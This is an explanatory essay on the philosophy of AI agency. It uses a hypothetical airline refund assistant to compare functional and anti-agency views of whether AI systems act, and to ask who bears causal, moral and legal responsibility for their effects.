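# AI systems that act and AI systems that interact: the distinction and what it means for responsibility

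## What it means to act, to interact and to be responsible

Some artificial intelligence systems make changes in the world themselves, such as paying out money, deleting files or steering cars. Others produce words for a person to read, and what happens next depends on what that person does. This difference bears on who should answer for a harm and how closely people need to watch a system. It is hard to define, partly because "acting" has a much stricter meaning in philosophy than in computer science.

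A hypothetical airline runs an assistant on a language model, a program that generates text in reply to text. The airline can deploy the same model in three ways. In deployment A, the assistant tells a customer what the refund rule is. In deployment B, it drafts a refund, and a clerk approves or rejects the draft. In deployment C, it issues the refund itself through a connection to the airline's payment system. Only the airline's arrangements around the model differ between the three deployments.

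Suppose a customer with a $400 ticket writes to ask how much she would get back if she cancelled, and the model mistakes her question for a request to cancel. In A, the worst result is an unwanted paragraph on how to apply. In B, a draft goes to the clerk, who may notice that she was only asking. In C, the refund goes through and her ticket is void. The same seat now costs $650, so the misreading leaves her $250 worse off.

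### Actions and events

Philosophers of action begin with a contrast like the one between the assistant in C doing something to her and something merely happening. A person's arm goes up when the person raises it, but also when somebody else pushes it. Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what is left if we subtract the fact that the arm goes up from the fact that the person raises it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* treats this as the classic form of the question, and its own contrast case is a sleeper whose arm moves because someone tickles them.

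The usual answer is that intention remains. Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson gave this answer its modern form in the 1950s and 1960s, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* calls the result the standard conception. On this view, something is an action only because of its link to an intentional action, and acting intentionally is closely tied to acting for a reason. Davidson took a reason to be a desire paired with a belief about how to satisfy it, and he added that the pair has to cause the movement. For example, Larry goes to Gus the barber wanting a haircut and believing he can get one there. He may also want a cream soda and believe that Gus has some, but if the soda played no part in getting him there, it is not why he went. Many later philosophers, following Michael Bratman, treat intention as a mental state of its own. Someone can spend years wanting clean teeth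 and knowing that dentists clean them before intending to go.

On Davidson's account, one event can also have several descriptions. A man flips a switch, turns on the light and, without knowing it, alerts a burglar. For Davidson this is a single action. The man did not alert the burglar intentionally, but it is still something he did, because he flipped the switch on purpose.

That gives a usable test for deployment C. The event there can also be described as producing a line of text in the format the payment system accepts, paying out $400, voiding a ticket, or costing a customer $250. Surely nobody intended the last. On the standard account, the assistant acted only if it intended the event under at least one of the other descriptions. If it did not, the refund just happened, or perhaps the airline did it. Whether software can have such an intention depends on what intentions are, and philosophers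 disagree about that.

The right desire and belief can cause a movement without making it intentional. Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his grip slips. His desire and belief caused the movement, but he did not let go on purpose. One common response is to require that the intention keep guiding the movement while it happens. So even if someone found a goal inside the assistant, and found that it caused the refund, they would still need to ask whether it did so in the right way.

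Some philosophers think this approach is too strict, since bacteria seem to pursue things without having beliefs about them. A looser account does not necessarily include software, though. Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, whose "minimal agency" covers bacteria, require an agent to maintain itself through its own metabolism, so they also exclude artificial systems.

### Agents in computer science

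Computer scientists require far less of an agent. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) quotes the main textbook on reinforcement learning, a method that trains programs by rewarding them for good outcomes. That textbook defines the "agent" as whatever learns and makes decisions, and the "environment" as everything outside it. The most popular general textbook on AI defines a rational agent as one that selects the action it expects to score best, given what it has perceived and what it already knows. Neither definition mentions intentions or reasons in the philosopher's sense. In this loose usage, anything that senses its surroundings and affects them can count as an agent.

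In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) are willing to use the word "agent" for a robotic vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room and switches itself on when dust builds up. They would rate it low across seven capacities, which include representing the environment, planning and learning. They observe that people do not usually use the word for programs that only recognise handwritten digits, because these programs only predict and sort.

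The loose sense is useful for engineering, but it does not sort the airline's three deployments. If the environment is everything outside the model, then it includes the customer, and a reply on her screen changes it, so deployment A qualifies along with C. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) offers a finer scale. It grades efficacy, the ability to perceive and causally affect an environment, from observation only up to comprehensive impact. An assistant that can only issue refunds would presumably rank near the bottom, as having a minor impact. But the scale measures how much a system can affect, not whether a person stands between the system and the effect, so it does not distinguish B from C, which move the same $400.

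### Direct and mediated effects

Chan and colleagues call the missing element directness of impact, the degree to which a system's actions affect the world "without mediation or intervention by a human". From this we can define a direct effect as a change that follows from a system's output with no human decision in between, and a mediated effect as a change that comes about because a person read or heard the output and acted on it. The refund in C is a direct effect. If the customer in A reads the rule and then cancels her ticket, the cancellation is a mediated effect. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) similarly write in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* that chatbots may have significant effects on society, but that those effects pass largely through human agents.

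B is harder to classify. The clerk's approval makes the refund a mediated effect, at least formally, but a clerk who approves four hundred drafts in an afternoon without opening them is deciding very little. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, reports on a symposium where philosophers and AI researchers raised a similar worry about people who gradually defer to systems that are right most of the time. The distinction becomes less clear as the clerk pays less attention, and Chan and colleagues' phrase "the degree to which" allows for this.

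Neither term measures harm. A wrong answer in A that reaches ten thousand customers could easily cost more than one bad refund in C.

"Interaction" also has a narrow meaning here, an exchange with people in which what one side contributes depends on what the other has just contributed. In the broadest sense that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records, any two things in a causal relationship interact, such as a fire and the log it burns. A subject of interaction is a system that takes part in exchanges with people and, in that role, changes anything beyond the exchange only through what those people then do. A subject of action is a system that itself brings about changes in the world. Some philosophers would add that it must have goals, reasons or intentions of its own.

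Conversing and having direct effects are separate properties, so there are four combinations.

| | Has direct effects | Has no direct effects |
|---|---|---|
| **Converses with people** | Tool-using agent | Chatbot |
| **Does not converse with people** | Trading program | Risk score that a human reviewer reads |

A trading program buys and sells shares without talking to anyone. Deployment A is a chatbot in the strict sense, a language model whose only output is a reply to a person. Deployment B belongs in the same category as long as the clerk's approval is a real decision. Deployment C is a tool-using agent, a language model connected to software that carries out its outputs, such as a browser or a payment service. It is both a subject of interaction and a subject of action. The two classes therefore overlap, and for a system like C it makes more sense to ask which of its effects are direct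 than which class it belongs to.

Systems in the remaining cell, which neither act nor interact, are easy to overlook but can matter a great deal. *Moral agency without responsibility?*, by Fritz, Brandt and colleagues, describes the "recidivism scores" that US courts consult in pretrial, parole and sentencing decisions, which estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. One widely used tool drew on 137 facts about each person but predicted no better than a simple formula using only age and number of previous convictions. Such a score does not converse with anyone or detain anyone itself, but a judge who relies on it may keep someone in prison.

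### Levels of responsibility

Counting the assistant in C as something that acts does not by itself make it responsible for anything. Chan and colleagues insist that calling a system an agent does not shift moral responsibility away from people. But "responsible" has several senses, and people who disagree about a case like C may have different ones in mind.

Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish four levels of responsibility, using a bank robbery example adapted from the philosopher Sven Nyholm. A driver who has a seizure and crashes into the bank, giving a robber the chance to get in, is only causally responsible. A child who helps with the robbery thinking it is a game intends her actions, so they are attributable to her. If she knows the point is to get money but does not see what is wrong with stealing, she is answerable, since she can give her reasons. The adult who drew her into it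 understands that stealing is wrong and is therefore accountable.

In deployment C, the assistant is a cause of the customer's loss. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, use a test from legal theory under which a cause is a necessary element of some set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. The model's output meets this test, as does the airline's decision to connect the model to the payment system and, probably, the wording of the customer's message. Causal responsibility is easy to establish, but it does little to settle who is to blame. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion, with no reason to expect one, has caused it but may not be to blame for it.

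The refund is attributable to the assistant only if the assistant intended to issue it, which brings us back to the standard account of action. In September 2024, Clatterbuck and colleagues thought it unclear whether even the AI agents then expected to arrive soon would do more than cause outcomes. Systems have become far more capable since, but the doubt was about intention and the grasp of reasons, and the ability to do longer or harder tasks does not obviously resolve it.

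C raises an interesting question about answerability, which Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, explains as being open, in principle, to demands for justification. Someone who asks "Why are you so short?" can at most be asking for an explanation, because nobody is short for a reason. If asked why it voided the ticket, the assistant will produce a fluent paragraph about the refund rule. That paragraph is a justification only if the system treated the rule as a reason when it acted, and it could instead be text that merely suits the question. Clatterbuck and colleagues find it implausible that language models understand their reasons in the relevant way.

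The manager who approved deployment C, by contrast, is clearly answerable, since anyone can sensibly ask why there was no confirmation step. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) applies the idea to the person an AI agent works for. She owes an explanation first, and can be blamed only if her reasons are inadequate.

The assistant could be accountable only if it understood that voiding the ticket wronged the customer, and Clatterbuck and colleagues do not expect such agents soon. The manager is a better candidate for accountability. If she knew that the model often treated questions as requests and launched it anyway, she seems blameworthy. If she tested it carefully and this was a freak error, it is less clear that anyone is accountable, and philosophers disagree about whether such cases leave a real gap in responsibility.

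"Accountable" has a second meaning in discussions of governance. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun 2025) defines an agent as accountable to a forum if the forum can request information about the agent's actions, discuss that information with it and impose sanctions. Accountability in this sense depends on institutional arrangements and does not require the agent to have moral insight. An airline can be accountable to a regulator in this way even when nobody at the airline has done wrong.

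Not everyone accepts the four levels. Three of them come from David Shoemaker's *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011), and Shoemaker does not rank them. According to a review of his later book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, judgements of attributability evaluate a person's character, judgements of answerability evaluate the person's judgement, and judgements of accountability evaluate the person's regard for others. Someone can be responsible in one of these senses and not in another. Clatterbuck and colleagues rank the three by sophistication, which is a useful simplification.

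Replying to Shoemaker, Smith argues that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. She denies that attributability is a form of responsibility, and she holds that accountability is answerability in cases where someone has violated a moral obligation to others. This dispute probably matters less for deployment C than it would for a person. Smith holds that people can be answerable only for what reflects their own evaluative judgements, meaning their sense of what counts as a reason for what. On her view, an assistant that makes no such judgements is merely a cause, and it would not be answerable on Shoemaker's view either.

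Legal liability is a legal duty to compensate someone or to bear a penalty, and it can exist without moral blame. Porter and colleagues, who follow the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart in separating it from moral responsibility, point out that no legal system treats an AI system as a legal person. On their account, the assistant can have tasks but no legal duties, so it cannot owe the customer her $250, though the airline can because it is a legal person.

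### Four views of the line

"Subject of action" and "subject of interaction" are not standard terms. Most authors use other words, and some draw the distinction differently. The meaning of "agent" is unsettled too. The symposium that Facal reports opened with the question of whether philosophers and AI researchers mean the same thing by agency, and its organisers did not claim to have answered it by the end.

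There are four competing views of cases like the airline's. The functional view is that a system acts when it changes its surroundings in pursuit of a goal, regardless of what goes on inside it. Other philosophers hold that language models converse but do not act, and Barandiaran suggested at the symposium that current AI may be intelligence without agency. A third view is that taking part in a conversation makes a machine a social partner of some kind. The fourth is that only people act, and machines play a part in what people do. Fritz and colleagues, for instance, reserve "agent" for human beings, but they want a separate description of what the machine causes, so that its moral significance is recognized alongside human responsibility.

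## The functional view: a system acts when it changes its surroundings toward a goal

On the functional view, the assistant in deployment C clearly acted. Its goal was the cancellation it interpreted the customer as requesting, and it refunded $400 to achieve that goal. For the view, this is enough for an action, whether or not the assistant also intended the refund in Davidson's sense or any other.

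The case for stopping there is mostly practical. The customer is $250 worse off whatever was going on inside the model. A regulator who wants fewer such losses can count refunds, read logs and test how the assistant handles ambiguous messages, but nobody has an agreed way to check a model for intentions. A spending limit blocks a payment whether or not the system has an inner life. A rule that covered only systems with real intentions would be hard to apply until philosophers agreed on what intentions are, and they don't seem close to agreeing. The philosopher Luciano Floridi recommends this change of question in a Moritz College of Law lecture, *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*. Floridi wants people to stop debating whether AI really thinks and ask what kind of agents these systems are and how we should respond as they spread.

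A system's internal workings may still help predict what it will do next, and functionalists can accept that. They deny only that those workings must be of a special kind for the system's behaviour to count as acting.

### Levels of abstraction

The most influential version of the view comes from Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*. They think people fail to agree on a definition of "agent" because they look for an absolute one, when any description of a thing depends on which of its features the describer observes. They call these features "observables" and a set of them a "level of abstraction". In their example, three people discuss what is probably a car. The would-be buyer notices that it has had one owner and is kept in a garage at night, the mechanic notices that the engine is not the original, and the economist notices that spare parts are expensive.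 Their descriptions differ without conflicting. People can still judge some levels better than others by how well each serves a given purpose.

At a very abstract level, an agent is anything that produces an effect, and an earthquake qualifies. Floridi and Sanders therefore move to a more detailed level. They treat a system as a set of possible states together with rules for passing from one state to the next, and they ask for three properties:

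- Interactivity: the system and its surroundings act on each other, so that a stimulus can change the system's state.
- Autonomy: the system can also change its state without a stimulus.
- Adaptability: its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state, so that it appears to learn from experience.

They illustrate the criteria with Menace, a machine that Donald Michie built from matchboxes and beads to play noughts and crosses. Each of roughly 300 boxes stands for a position on the board, and the coloured beads inside stand for the legal moves. To make a move, the operator draws a bead at random from the box for the current position. After a loss, the operator removes the beads that Menace used. After a draw, the operator adds one duplicate of each, and after a win, three. Eventually Menace stops losing.

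Someone who watches a single game sees Menace respond to moves and make unpredictable ones of its own, so it is interactive and autonomous. Someone who watches a whole tournament also sees it improve, which makes it adaptable and therefore an agent. But someone who can look into the boxes sees only a fixed procedure for adding and removing beads. Because the rules never change, Menace is not adaptable at that level and so is not an agent.

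The airline's assistant behaves much the same way. A customer sees messages and replies. Each message affects what the assistant does next, and the same question may get different answers on different days for no visible reason, so the assistant looks both interactive and autonomous. If the airline retrains the model every month on past complaints, a customer who watches for a year will also see it learn. An engineer who inspects the model between two rounds of training will see a fixed set of numbers and no learning.

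All of this applies equally to deployments A and C. A reply on a screen is enough for interactivity, so the three criteria don't depend on whether the assistant can reach the payment system. Interaction here is part of agency rather than an alternative to it, so a chatbot that is also autonomous and adaptable is an agent. The computer scientists' loose sense of "agent" gives the same result.

Menace also shows a weakness in this approach, because it stops counting as an agent when somebody opens the boxes. Floridi and Sanders respond that users of commercial software normally cannot see the code, so a level that hides the code is the right one for them. That seems fair for a user deciding what to expect from a program. It is a much worse guide for a regulator, because the refund assistant's refunds would be just as much its own actions if its code were published.

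### Accountable without being responsible

Floridi and Sanders imagine watching two figures in a hospital, H and W, through a security camera. Both monitor a patient, make decisions based on new information and revise their procedures according to which treatments have worked. H kills the patient and W cures her. One is human and the other artificial, but the camera does not show which. If an action is morally significant whenever it can cause moral good or evil, then both are moral agents.

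Critics can object that an artificial agent has no goals, intentions or freedom. Floridi and Sanders answer that engineers already build goal-directed systems, that outside observers have no privileged access to anyone's intentions, and that an adaptive system could have acted differently had it chosen differently. They give more weight to the objection that it makes no sense to hold such a system responsible, and they agree that scolding a program would be ridiculous.

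But Floridi and Sanders deny that this settles the matter, because people can identify the source of a good or bad outcome without deciding whether that source deserves praise or blame. A search-and-rescue dog is the source of a rescue, although the dog treats the search as a game. Oedipus was the source of his father's death and of his marriage to his mother, although he was trying to avoid both. Floridi and Sanders call such a source "accountable" and reserve "responsible" for a source that also had the right intentional states. On these definitions, an artificial agent can be accountable without being responsible.

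This is far weaker than accountability in Clatterbuck and colleagues' sense or in Kun's, since it requires neither moral understanding nor a forum that can impose sanctions. It amounts to little more than causing something that matters morally. The assistant in C could easily be accountable in this way, and so could the assistant in A if its wrong answers did harm, but establishing that would not get the customer her $250.

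The functional view does let people evaluate a system by its behaviour. Floridi and Sanders suggest setting a threshold for its observable behaviour. An email filter, for instance, is good if it misfiles no more than an agreed percentage of messages. The airline could tolerate one unrequested refund in ten thousand. If the assistant exceeded that, the airline could repair, disconnect or delete it, much as antivirus software repairs, quarantines or deletes an infected file.

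None of this seems to require the word "accountable", though. A pharmacist can reject a batch of pills for exceeding a contamination limit without holding the pills to account. Figà-Talamanca similarly argues in *From AI to Octopi and Back* that people can deal with the moral significance of what a technology does without holding it accountable. Floridi and Sanders want the word because it may be impossible to trace a given harm to an individual programmer. Large teams write software, often from ready-made parts of uncertain origin, and programs increasingly modify themselves. Calling the program accountable means that there is always something to identify and fix.

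The danger is that we overlook the people who built the system. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the same levels of abstraction to argue that we should keep considering them. At the designer's level, a program that cannot alter its own rules is carrying out what the designer wrote, and the designer is fully responsible for its behaviour. The paper concludes that the designer would keep strong responsibility even if the program could rewrite itself and became highly autonomous. Floridi and Sanders could accept most of this, since accountability in their sense does not take responsibility away from anyone. But a manager at the airline who announced that "the assistant is accountable" would probably want listeners to think that the assistant was responsible instead of the people behind it.

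### Agency without intelligence

Floridi later extended the argument from morality to the nature of AI. *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (Floridi, 2023) argues that engineers have separated the ability to act successfully from the need to be intelligent. On this account, language models work statistically on the form of text rather than on its meaning, as people do, and achieve similar results without understanding anything.

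Floridi contrasts this with a sea wave, which changes the beach but cannot learn to do it better. ChatGPT could improve, because its makers had tuned it with reinforcement learning. Floridi observes that until recently people had met this kind of agency only in animals, or in what they took to be gods and spirits. He evidently counts even a chatbot as an agent, since his example was ChatGPT, which at that time did little except reply to people.

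A system can succeed at a task without understanding it, partly because people adapt the environment to suit the machine, which Floridi calls enveloping. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, which opens a discussion of Floridi's work, gives the example of a dishwasher. It gets plates as clean as a person would, by a completely different process, because somebody built a closed box in which that process works. The airline's payment interface is also an envelope. It accepts a refund only as a line of text in a fixed format, which language models are very good at producing. Much of the assistant's power in C comes from the airline having set up its systems so that text is enough to issue a refund.

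Floridi keeps this thesis in his newer work. His latest book, *Esto no es inteligencia* ("this is not intelligence"; Floridi, 2026), first appeared in Italian in 2025 as *La differenza fondamentale*. According to Montanucci (2026), in *La differenza fondamentale by Luciano Floridi*, the book locates the critical challenge in how people design, govern and deploy AI, not in AI itself. The lecture at Moritz more bluntly describes systems that solve problems and shape outcomes with no understanding, intention or genuine reasoning.

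Floridi's claim about intelligence has held up less well than his claim about agency. In 2023 he supported it partly with ChatGPT's mistakes, such as its failure to name the only daughter of Laura's mother. Current models handle such riddles easily. His remaining argument is that statistical processing of the form of text cannot amount to understanding, however good the results, and many philosophers dispute that. The functional view does not depend on who is right. Even if the airline's model understood the refund rule perfectly, the refund would still be something the assistant did.

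### Degrees of agency

At any one level of abstraction, a system either meets Floridi and Sanders' criteria or does not. Other functional accounts produce a profile of the system, which is more useful in the airline case, where the question is what changes between A and C.

Chan and colleagues identify four characteristics that make a system more agentic: directness of impact, goal-directedness, long-term planning and underspecification, the degree to which a system can reach a goal without instructions on how to do it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, instead use autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Their definition of efficacy leaves out directness, so a forecasting model that a central bank relies on could score high on it even though it affects the world only through people.

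Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, proposes five dimensions of agency. The basic one is goal-directedness, without which a system is not an agent. Dung sets a low bar for it. Following Daniel Dennett, he holds that a system has goals if attributing them is useful for predicting, understanding or controlling its behaviour. A chess program qualifies because it helps to think of it as trying to capture the queen. A pocket calculator does not, because it doesn't keep seeking any particular state. Dung gives higher scores to systems that weigh the expected value of different outcomes and choose accordingly.

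The remaining dimensions describe how a system pursues its goals. Autonomy is the ability to start behaving without being prompted and, at higher levels, to rely more on learning than on what the designer built in. Efficacy, which Dung takes from Chan and colleagues, is the ability to affect the world without going through anyone else. Planning requires having learned that some outcomes are worth reaching only because they lead to others. Intentionality is the standard philosophical conception of agency, treated here as one of five dimensions. Dung proposes that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs, in a fairly undemanding sense, and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them.

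Applying these definitions to the airline gives roughly the following.

| Dimension | A: answers the customer | B: drafts a refund for the clerk | C: issues the refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Goal-directedness** | At least minimal | At least minimal | At least minimal |
| **Autonomy** | None, since it waits for a message | None | None |
| **Efficacy** | None | None, if the clerk really decides | At least low |
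| **Planning** | At least minimal | At least minimal | At least minimal |
| **Intentionality** | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

The model is the same in all three columns, and only the efficacy row changes. B's efficacy depends on how attentive the clerk is. Dung gives a system no efficacy if a person takes in its information and then acts, but low efficacy if the system is in control and a person merely supervises. If the clerk is inattentive, B is roughly in the second situation.

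C is hard to score. Dung reserves high efficacy for systems that act on the physical world without help or monitoring, and gives a video game character low efficacy because its world is virtual. The assistant in C works without monitoring, but it changes records in a payment system and a booking system, which are not obviously physical. But those records determine who may board an aeroplane, so it seems wrong to rank them with a video game.

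Dung also says that one system has more agency than another overall when it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on some. By that rule, C has more agency than A. The airline gave the assistant more agency by connecting it to a payment system, without changing the model.

That may sound absurd, like saying that a person becomes more of an agent when handed a set of keys, but Dung accepts a similar result for people. Someone with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving their eyes, scores high on every other dimension but lacks efficacy, so Dung describes their agency as diminished. It seems more natural to say that such a person is fully an agent who has lost most of the means of acting. If so, efficacy measures what a system is in a position to do, and C is the same agent as A (or the same non-agent) with more means of acting. The wording hardly matters for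 the airline's purposes, because the connection to the payment system exposes customers to unwanted refunds either way.

Autonomy can also change without any change in the model. Suppose the airline set a timer that started the assistant every night to look for cancelled flights and refund the passengers. The assistant would no longer wait for someone to write to it, which is roughly Dung's requirement for minimal autonomy. So at least two of the five dimensions depend on how a company deploys a model, and an assessment of the model alone would miss them.

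### From chatbot to tool-using agent

Engineers usually turn a chatbot into an agent by adding software around the language model. They may also train the model to use that software better, but the software itself is fairly ordinary.

Memory is a store of text from earlier conversations. A program picks out the parts that look relevant and adds them to what the model receives, so the assistant can take account of a complaint from last month. For planning, the software has the model write out the steps of a task and carry them out in order, feeding each result back in before the next step. In self-checking, the model or a second model reviews a draft before the system uses it. In the customer's case, that review might have caught the difference between asking about a cancellation and requesting one.

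A tool is software that the model can call. In deployment C, the model produces a line of text that names the refund function, the ticket and the amount. Another program detects lines in that format, passes the instruction to the payment system and returns the result to the model as text. Finally, engineers can connect the model to other agents, so that the output of one becomes the input of the next.

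Of these additions, only tools create direct effects, and only some tools do. A tool that looks up the refund rule gives the model better information but doesn't change the customer's ticket. The same is true of an early pairing that Floridi mentions, in which ChatGPT passed mathematical questions to the calculation program Wolfram Alpha. By contrast, a tool that writes to the booking system or sends a payment can make changes that remain after the conversation ends.

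A system without tools that produce direct effects can still produce them through other agents. If the assistant in A could message a second agent with access to payments, a misreading by the assistant could lead the second agent to issue a refund. No person would have decided anything along the way, so the refund would be a direct effect of the pair. An airline that checked only the first assistant's permissions would miss the problem.

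Without a tool that changes something, an assistant can only describe its plan in a message. Once it has such a tool, memory and planning affect how much can go wrong. If the assistant wrongly notes that the customer wants to cancel, it can repeat the mistake in her next conversation. If it plans ten steps and carries them all out before anyone checks, one misreading can affect her hotel and her return flight as well as her ticket.

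The models in A and C both only produce text, but a person receives it in A and a payment program receives it in C. This also complicates a common way of drawing the line, found in Dung's claim that language models without additions lack efficacy because they only produce text. A functionalist should therefore assess the model, tools and permissions together, since no refund happens without all of them.

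### Thermostats and tentacles

The most common worry about the functional view is that it counts too many things as agents. A thermostat changes its surroundings toward a goal by measuring the temperature of a room, comparing it with a setting and switching the heater on or off, yet few people would call it an agent. Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics (the study of control in animals and machines), used the thermostat in 1948 as an example of feedback, in which a system uses the results of what it has done to correct what it does next.

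Floridi and Sanders can exclude an ordinary thermostat because, although it is interactive, it only responds to its inputs and never changes its own rules. They allow that a hospital thermostat would be an agent if it monitored patients' well-being and could regulate its own criteria for heating the ward. *Discovering Agents* offers a causal test that an ordinary thermostat would presumably fail too, since only systems that would adapt if their actions influenced the world differently count as agents.

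A test of adaptability that excludes the thermostat should also exclude the refund assistant, which does not change its rules between rounds of training, at least from the engineer's point of view. Since the assistant can empty an airline's account in an afternoon, adaptability looks like a poor guide to risk.

One could also accept the conclusion. In *Can Artificial Agents Act?*, Striano (2024) argues that purposeful behaviour is enough for agency, provided it is understood as part of a wider system of interactions, and wants to extend agency to artificial entities in general. The graded accounts fall in between. A thermostat maintains a temperature and heats a room with no human decision each time, so on Dung's scale it probably has some goal-directedness and some efficacy, but no learned planning and no reasons it can reflect on. It would then score higher on efficacy than the most capable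 chatbot. That seems right if the question is who needs to be told before the heating comes on, and seems odd only if "agent" is meant as praise.

Figà-Talamanca uses the octopus to raise a harder problem. About three-fifths of an octopus's nervous system is in its tentacles. A tentacle can explore by touch and taste without instructions from the brain, and it keeps its reflexes for up to three hours after being cut off. When an octopus brings food to its mouth, the tentacle's own nerves determine where it has to bend. The tentacle also seems to store movement patterns the animal has learned. It is therefore interactive, autonomous and adaptable, which makes it an agent by Floridi and Sanders' criteria, yet the agent is surely the octopus.

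Figà-Talamanca explains that a tentacle lacks "functional unity". If a severed tentacle moved exactly as an attached one does when it fetches food, nobody could say that it was fetching, because there would be no mouth to bring the food to and the movement might be only a twitch. The movement is fetching only because of its place in the life of the whole animal. In the same way, software in a self-driving car calculates routes and sends signals to the wheels, but it is driving only because a person has decided to go somewhere. Likewise, the refund assistant's output would be a refund only because there is an airline with customers and a refund policy.

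That much is true of human employees too. The clerk's keystroke in B is an approval only because of the airline's rules, but the clerk is still an agent. Figà-Talamanca anticipates a version of this reply, about sailors who each do one job on a ship. Their jobs make full sense only as part of navigating, but an onlooker can still recognise that each sailor, unlike the ship's compass, is doing something on purpose.

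The refund assistant less clearly belongs with the compass. Its log would show it finding the booking, working out the amount, submitting the refund and, if the payment failed, trying again. These steps would look purposeful even to a reader who knew nothing about the customer. Nor does the customer's own purpose best explain what happened, since she wanted a figure and the assistant was pursuing a cancellation.

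Figà-Talamanca could still reply that the tentacle's goals belong to the octopus, just as AI systems' goals come from programmers and users. Functional unity requires a system to generate its own goals as well as pursue them, so neither qualifies. Barandiaran and Almendros rely on a similar requirement when they deny that language models are agents. The dispute is then about whether it matters where a goal comes from, and the octopus example doesn't settle that. A functionalist can call the tentacle an agent at one level of abstraction and part of an agent at another, as Floridi and Sanders already do with companies and the people in them.

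For risk, the origin of the goal usually matters less than what the system can do to pursue it. A severed tentacle that could still drag a swimmer under would be dangerous regardless of whose purposes it had once served. For responsibility, the origin matters much more, because it leads back to the people who set the goal or failed to limit it. Figà-Talamanca would rather describe AI systems as "responsive and contested scaffolds", meaning parts of the environment that people use for their own ends, that react partly on their own, and that make it hard to say whose action the result is. The $400 refund is contested in that sense, but an engineer who has to prevent another one will start with the system that issued it.

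## The view that language models converse but do not act

*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) argues that a language model can hold a conversation but cannot act, largely because none of its goals are its own. On this view, the software in deployment C went through a series of steps that ended in a refund, and any purpose in those steps belonged to people. A functionalist, by contrast, would say that the refund assistant has a goal regardless of where the goal came from.

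They do not mean that language models are trivial. They criticise people who dismiss the models as "stochastic parrots", because the phrase suggests that the only danger is people taking the models seriously. They want a description that recognises how much the models can do, and how much they might change people's lives, without calling them agents.

### Three conditions for agency

Their test comes from a 2009 paper by Barandiaran and two colleagues, who compared definitions of agency from philosophy, psychology, robotics and software engineering. What the definitions had in common was "a system doing something by itself according to some goals or norms". The 2009 paper drew three conditions from this phrase and treated them as necessary and jointly sufficient:

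- Individuality: the system produces itself, or at least keeps itself going, and in doing so sets itself apart from its surroundings.
- Normativity: the system's survival depends on what it does, so some things are good for it and others are bad.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system adjusts its dealings with its surroundings to suit those norms, which makes it the source of what happens.

A bacterium that swims towards a higher concentration of sugar meets all of these conditions. Its metabolism constantly produces the molecules it consists of, including the membrane that separates it from the water. If that process stops, the bacterium falls apart. Sugar is therefore good for it, and a poison that damages the membrane is bad for it, whether or not anyone is observing. By swimming towards the sugar and absorbing it, the bacterium serves its own needs.

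The asymmetry condition exists because things can go well for a system without the system doing anything. A nurse who turns a patient in bed may give the patient what they need, but it is the nurse who acts.

Agency can have a basis other than metabolism. Barandiaran and Almendros think that in people, a network of habits can sustain itself in a similar way. For example, someone who thinks of herself as a philosopher struggles over a sentence because she wants to write a good paper. Her goal for the sentence depends on her plans, which depend on her identity as a philosopher, and she maintains that identity by acting on it.

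ChatGPT fails the individuality condition because it relies on people to build it and keep it running. It is hard even to say what the agent would be. It could be the text passing through the model, the fixed operations that transform the text, or the hardware, which is unaffected by what it processes.

ChatGPT also has no norms of its own. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model to reduce the error in its predictions. Engineers choose how to measure that error, and answering badly does not threaten ChatGPT's existence. Barandiaran and Almendros also point out that models can often find a mistake, but only when asked to look for one. This evidence is weaker now that developers train models to check their work as they go, which the paper mentions, but engineers still set the standard the models are trained to meet.

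Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that a language model only partly fails the asymmetry condition. ChatGPT does nothing until it receives a prompt, and the underlying model stores nothing as it works. They compare the model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to know what he was doing. But a language model uses what it has already written to choose the next word, so it helps to steer its own later output.

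In deployment C, the customer's message started the assistant, the airline's rules determined what counted as a mistake, and the assistant had nothing to lose by making one.

### Operations, tasks and actions

Barandiaran and Almendros call what the assistant did an operation, a sequence of events that an observer can interpret as leading to some end state. In an action, by contrast, the agent who performs it determines what it is for. They use the word "task" for something that can be either, depending on who or what does it. Issuing a refund is a task because it is an action when the clerk in B approves the refund and an operation when the software in C issues it, even though the customer's bank statement looks the same.

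Barandiaran and Almendros offer an explanation for why the assistant's log still looks purposeful. They call language models "purpose-structured", because they learned from text that people wrote for a purpose, and "purpose-bounded", because further training keeps their output within limits that make sense to people. The log resembles the work of someone trying to issue a refund because the model learned from the writing of people who were trying to do things.

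This explains where the pattern came from, but a new clerk also learns procedures from other people, and the clerk's refunds are still actions. The difference has to come from the three conditions, so the distinction between operations and actions depends on how sound those conditions are.

The distinction also does not separate the airline's deployments, because the assistant performs operations whether it answers a question in A or issues a refund in C. Someone could accept all of this and still call the assistant in C a subject of action in the weaker sense, since it brought about the refund with no human decision in between. Barandiaran and Almendros's objection is that the goal was not the assistant's own.

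### The ghost in the conversation

They call ChatGPT an "interlocutor automaton". It is an automaton because it carries out long sequences of operations without help but cannot set its own norms. It is an interlocutor both because it takes part in conversations and because it stands between users and an enormous body of digitised writing, letting users question that writing as if it were a "library-that-talks".

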